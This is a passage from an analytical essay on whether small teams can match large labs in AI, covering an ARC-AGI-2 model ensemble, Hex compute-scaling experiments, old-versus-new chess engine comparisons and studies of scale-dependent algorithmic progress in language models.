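Johan Land, an independent researcher, held the record on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 72.9 percent of the puzzles. The best entry based on a single company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2 percent.

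Land's system sends each puzzle to three existing models, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and collects up to 29 answers. Land trained no model himself. Some requests present the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and others ask for a program that produces the answer. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read every answer and the reasoning behind it, and each copy picks the best two. The test allows two guesses, so the system submits the pair with the most support. A majority vote would often fail on hard puzzles because the models tend to make the same mistake. On a public set with 167 test grids, choosing answers with the three copies of GPT-5.2 solved seven more grids than a majority vote did.

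The official test cost $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for all 120. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 52.9 percent at $1.90 per puzzle, so Land gained 20 percentage points for about 20 times the price. His method clearly improved on the models, but most of the ability it used came from training that companies had already paid for. If that training counts, the result came from an enormous project, although Land did the final part alone.

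Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, and the organisers announced its record score on 3 February 2026. Within days, Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think beat it with 84.6 percent. Land himself had pointed out that newer models were closing the gap at a fraction of the cost. He could rebuild the system on stronger models, but its lead over the best single model would probably be smaller. The result was also not superhuman, since at least two people had solved each puzzle.

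### Counting the teams that failed

The small teams in this history are known because they succeeded, and nobody knows how many others failed. Because of this selection bias, a list of successes by small teams can't show how much team size matters.

The contrary cases are also subject to selection bias. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are famous because they worked, and a company can drop a failing project without telling anyone. Companies can also choose problems that small groups have brought within reach. DeepMind entered Go when tree search was established and move prediction was improving quickly, so it was first to reach superhuman play partly because of good timing.

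Competitions with a fixed set of entrants are more useful because their results include the losers. CASP is the best example here. In 2020, dozens of academic groups worked on the same problem at the same time and none came close to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which supports the case for large teams. But that is one contest, and DeepMind differed from the other entrants in more than team size.

Small teams were first at backgammon, checkers and two-player poker, but no large company was seriously competing in any of them. Ataraxos is stronger evidence of what small teams can do, because it succeeded in a game where DeepMind had fallen short, though DeepMind was no longer working on that game.

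### What a second team knows

A team that comes second knows the goal is reachable and usually has a rough idea of the method. Baker's group needed only an outline of AlphaFold 2 to start on RoseTTAFold.

OpenAI measured part of this advantage by accident. During the ten months of training, its engineers changed OpenAI Five's network, rewards and game version more than twenty times. They then trained a new copy from scratch with the final settings. Training the new copy took about a fifth as much computing, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the original. The team, the game and the basic method were the same, so most of the reduction came from already knowing which settings to use. Berner and colleagues pointed out that they could not have started with this smaller run, because they had learned those settings during the first one.

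Knowing that a method works, and how, isn't always enough to reproduce it on a smaller budget. TStarBot-X's developers knew that league training worked and had DeepMind's published account of it, but their faithful copy failed. They needed new ideas to make the method work with less computing power.

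## Studies that vary compute and algorithm separately

Most of the comparisons so far changed methods and computing power at the same time. When Ataraxos overtook DeepNash, for example, it had both a better learning method and faster chips. Some researchers have separated the two by giving one program different amounts of computing power, or by running old and new programs on the same machine.

### Training compute in Hex

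Andy Jones, working alone, trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex and measured how their strength depended on training compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits the experiment because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the AlphaZero training loop on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the size of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version for the same board, about 700 million games in all. Jones set the top of the rating scale using MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best networks played about as well as MoHex.

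The training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, and the games took another 100. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total would cost about $1,200. Jones kept the cost low by using very small networks and running the rules and the search on the graphics card, much as the Generals.io group later did with its simulator.

On every board, once a network played better than random, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo until play was nearly perfect. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Christiano pointed out to Jones that a very simple model gives the same result: each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of the numbers, and so has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence.

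He also varied play-time compute, letting the programs examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could make up for about a 15-fold cut in play-time compute. A program that examines 150 positions per move would play about as well as one that had ten times the training but examines only ten positions. Extra training reduces total compute only if the program will play a lot. A project that reports only its training compute may have replaced some training with computing during play, which the reported figure would leave out.

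### From a small Hex board to Go

Perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. The 9×9 board needed just under three hours on one GPU, so a 10×10 board should need about 21 hours and an 11×11 board about six days. A 19×19 board, the size used in Go, is ten steps up from 9×9. At the same rate, it would need about 282 million (7¹⁰) times as much compute as the 9×9 board, or about 850 million GPU-hours (97,000 GPU-years).

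KataGo's second run reached a superhuman level on a 19×19 Go board with 1.4 GPU-years of compute. Playing better than people is much easier than playing perfectly. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo, a Hex program trained with as much compute as KataGo would be about 2,400 Elo short of perfect play, and the best human players might be even further from it. Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play in Go.

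There are other reasons to distrust the extrapolation. Jones's formula, fitted to small boards, predicted the results on larger ones well, but only over a few steps at most. When he rated every version against a single strong opponent instead, his fitted values implied a factor of nearly ten per step rather than seven, which raises the estimate more than twentyfold over ten steps. Unlike Go networks, his networks had no built-in way to apply a pattern learned in one part of the board to another, so a larger board gave them much more to learn. Go also has captures and ko fights, which Hex lacks.

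The relation between compute and strength seems to hold in other small games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They also found that strength grew predictably with network size, so a team could work out in advance which size would make the best use of its budget.

### Old and new chess programs

Jones used the same learning method throughout, so his results show how much extra compute helps but not how much a better method would. Researchers can compare both effects in chess because some programs from the 1990s still run on modern machines.

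The earliest broad estimate comes from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which used published records on logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the progress in both games.

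Grace warned that her data were noisy. In 2008, for instance, the Swedish rating list for chess programs moved to faster computers at about the time a much stronger version of the program Rybka appeared. The top rating jumped, and she needed other lists that had kept their old hardware to separate the two effects. Some of her other examples were known mainly because progress on them had been fast, so they probably overstate typical progress.

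A later study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), found a much larger role for computing. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 Elo, and differences in computing accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. In Go, the corresponding gain was 246 Elo. But later programs had better software as well as faster machines, so a statistical fit of strength against computing will attribute to hardware much of the gain that came from better software.

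Christiano proposed a cleaner test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of it. It has two parts:

1. Run the old program on the hardware of its time, and find how little computing the new program needs to match it.
2. Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much computing the old program needs to match it.

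Suppose the new program can match the old program's performance with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new program. The software then became 100 times more efficient at the old scale and 10,000 times more efficient at the new one, so part of the progress came from adapting the software to bigger computers.

hippke (2021), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, compared two versions of the free chess program Stockfish in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match version 13, from 2021. In a separate test, version 13 matched version 3 with about 1/27 of the computing, though that figure comes from only ten games. The two factors are close, so the improvement over these eight years seems to have depended little on how much computing the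 programs used.

Affordable processors had become about eight times faster over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 that much more computing power raised its rating by 189 Elo. This is half the gap between the versions on an independent rating list, but only 30 percent of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests against earlier versions, which overstate progress.

hippke then matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s. On a modern processor, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Rebel's rating on a 1994 home computer was 1,215 Elo below Stockfish's on the modern machine. About 200 times as much computing raised Rebel by 274 Elo, so hippke attributed 23 percent of the gap to hardware and 77 percent to software.

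| Comparison | Share credited to hardware |
|---|---|
| Grace: chess over about four decades | About half |
| Thompson and colleagues: chess, 1957–2019 | 88 percent of variation in strength |
| hippke: Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 30 to 50 percent |
| hippke: Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 23 percent |

The last figure depends on changing the computer first and the program second. In another of hippke's tests, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel while examining 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million. Stockfish therefore gained about 940 Elo between 20,000 positions per move and the 17.5 million of the main match. That is about 320 Elo for each tenfold increase, compared with only about 120 for Rebel. If the program were changed first, perhaps half of the total gain would be attributed to the faster computer. This calculation is rough because the tests used different time limits and the ratings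 come from different lists, but it suggests that Stockfish benefits much more from a fast computer than Rebel does.

Some of what counts as software here also took computing power to produce. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, and training it takes more computing power than programmers in the 1990s had. Christiano had wanted to exclude this kind of knowledge for that reason.

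Even so, older hardware could have supported much stronger play. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke had already slowed down Stockfish 8, which didn't use a neural network. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. Deep Blue beat him three years later, with IBM's hardware making up for less advanced software.

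### Ideas that help more at large scale

A new method can save the same proportion of computing at every scale, or a larger proportion as the scale grows. In this invented example, method A always needs a third of the old method's computing. Method B saves nothing at 100 GPU-hours, but its saving grows with the square root of the old method's GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours with the old method | With method A | With method B | Saving from A | Saving from B |
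|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 100 | 3 times | None |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 1,000 | 3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 333,333 | 10,000 | 3 times | 100 times |

A student who tested both methods at 100 GPU-hours would keep A and discard B, even though B would be far more valuable to a company working at the largest scale. If most important ideas are like B, small teams have trouble recognising them and benefit little from them.

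Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this is what happened in language models. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this reduction, they trained small models with recent techniques removed, as Wu had done for KataGo. Most techniques cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9 together. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. KataGo's separate factors may also overlap.

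Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | Yes |
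| Other improvements | 2.6 times | No |

Together these changes amount to a gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the progress if every doubling counts equally. The total gain might have been only 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is very little compute. Hardware improved about 32-fold in a decade, so someone working at that scale may have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

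The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was more than a million times the smallest budget used to fit the trend, so a small error in the trend becomes very large when extended that far. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on the choice of training text. They cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, who claim in its title that progress in this kind of training is "mostly coming from data".

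The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same extra technique, which halves the computing they need. The series seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, which means no progress.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had fitted formulas to the results of published models. They found hardly any scale-dependent gains, since allowing the savings to grow with scale changed little. However, newer models were usually both larger and better designed, and a statistical fit has trouble separating the two effects, as it does in chess. The controlled experiments therefore deserve more weight, although they used small models.

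Economists and forecasters have begun to account for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that new algorithms help equally at every scale, but it notes that the gains could be much larger for those with bigger budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) accepts that progress has been biased towards large scales and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise performance only up to a limit set by the available compute. It calls the 2025 evidence conclusive, which seems too strong because much of the estimated gain comes from extrapolation.

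### The computing needed to find an idea

An idea that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 published techniques used to train two leading open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each technique, it adds up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

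About half of the techniques needed no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs). For example, the transformer's inventors ran all their published experiments on one machine with eight GPUs, using about 4 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at full speed could do that in about 11 hours, for $22 at $2 an hour, though in practice it would take two or three times as long.

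These totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale. Barnett points out that researchers might have managed with less computing if it had been scarce, so his figures don't show the minimum an idea requires.

New techniques may also be getting harder for small groups to afford. Among techniques that needed substantial computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost nearly doubled each year. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical new technique would need about 1,000 H100s. A quarter of the techniques required almost no training because they only made the same calculations run faster, but testing some of these took hundreds of processors.

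Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise a scale-dependent idea before they have spent a lot on it. The balance between network size and training text illustrates this better than the transformer, which already had a clear advantage in the group's own small experiments. An influential rule from 2020 gave the wrong balance, partly because its developers had tested it on small models. At that size, the old rule and its replacement worked about equally well, so a team with a small budget had little chance of noticing the error.

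### How the game programs compare

The Hex results and the game histories both suggest that small budgets sometimes suffice because the game is easier to learn. One person can run a learning method on a small Hex board in three hours, but running the same method on a large board may take more compute than one person has. Similarly, TD-Gammon and the early Go networks used nearly the same learning rule, but Go is a much harder game than backgammon.

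KataGo gained even more from extra computing than Jones's figure suggests. Between its second and third runs, it gained about 900 Elo for each tenfold increase in GPU time, although Elo differences that large are unreliable and some of the gain probably came from changes to its training.

The size of the savings is harder to reconcile with the chess studies. Stockfish became about 32 times more efficient in eight years, roughly 1.5 times per year, with many people working on it. Ataraxos came three years after DeepNash and still had an advantage of about 60 to 90 times after allowing for hardware. Pluribus's blueprint took about 1/480 as much computing as Libratus's. Christiano would expect this difference, because Stratego and six-player poker had attracted far less work than chess. But DeepNash and Libratus were also single programs that nobody had tried to make more efficient, so they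 were easier to improve on than a chess record that many programmers had already improved.

The game programs also use some techniques that help most at small scale, which hardly appear in the language-model studies. KataGo's early advantage over Leela Zero and the lead from extra rewards in Generals.io both shrank as training continued. A company training at the largest scale has little reason to keep such techniques, so few of them would appear in Barnett's list of methods used in large models. They may be the most useful kind of idea for a small team to look for.
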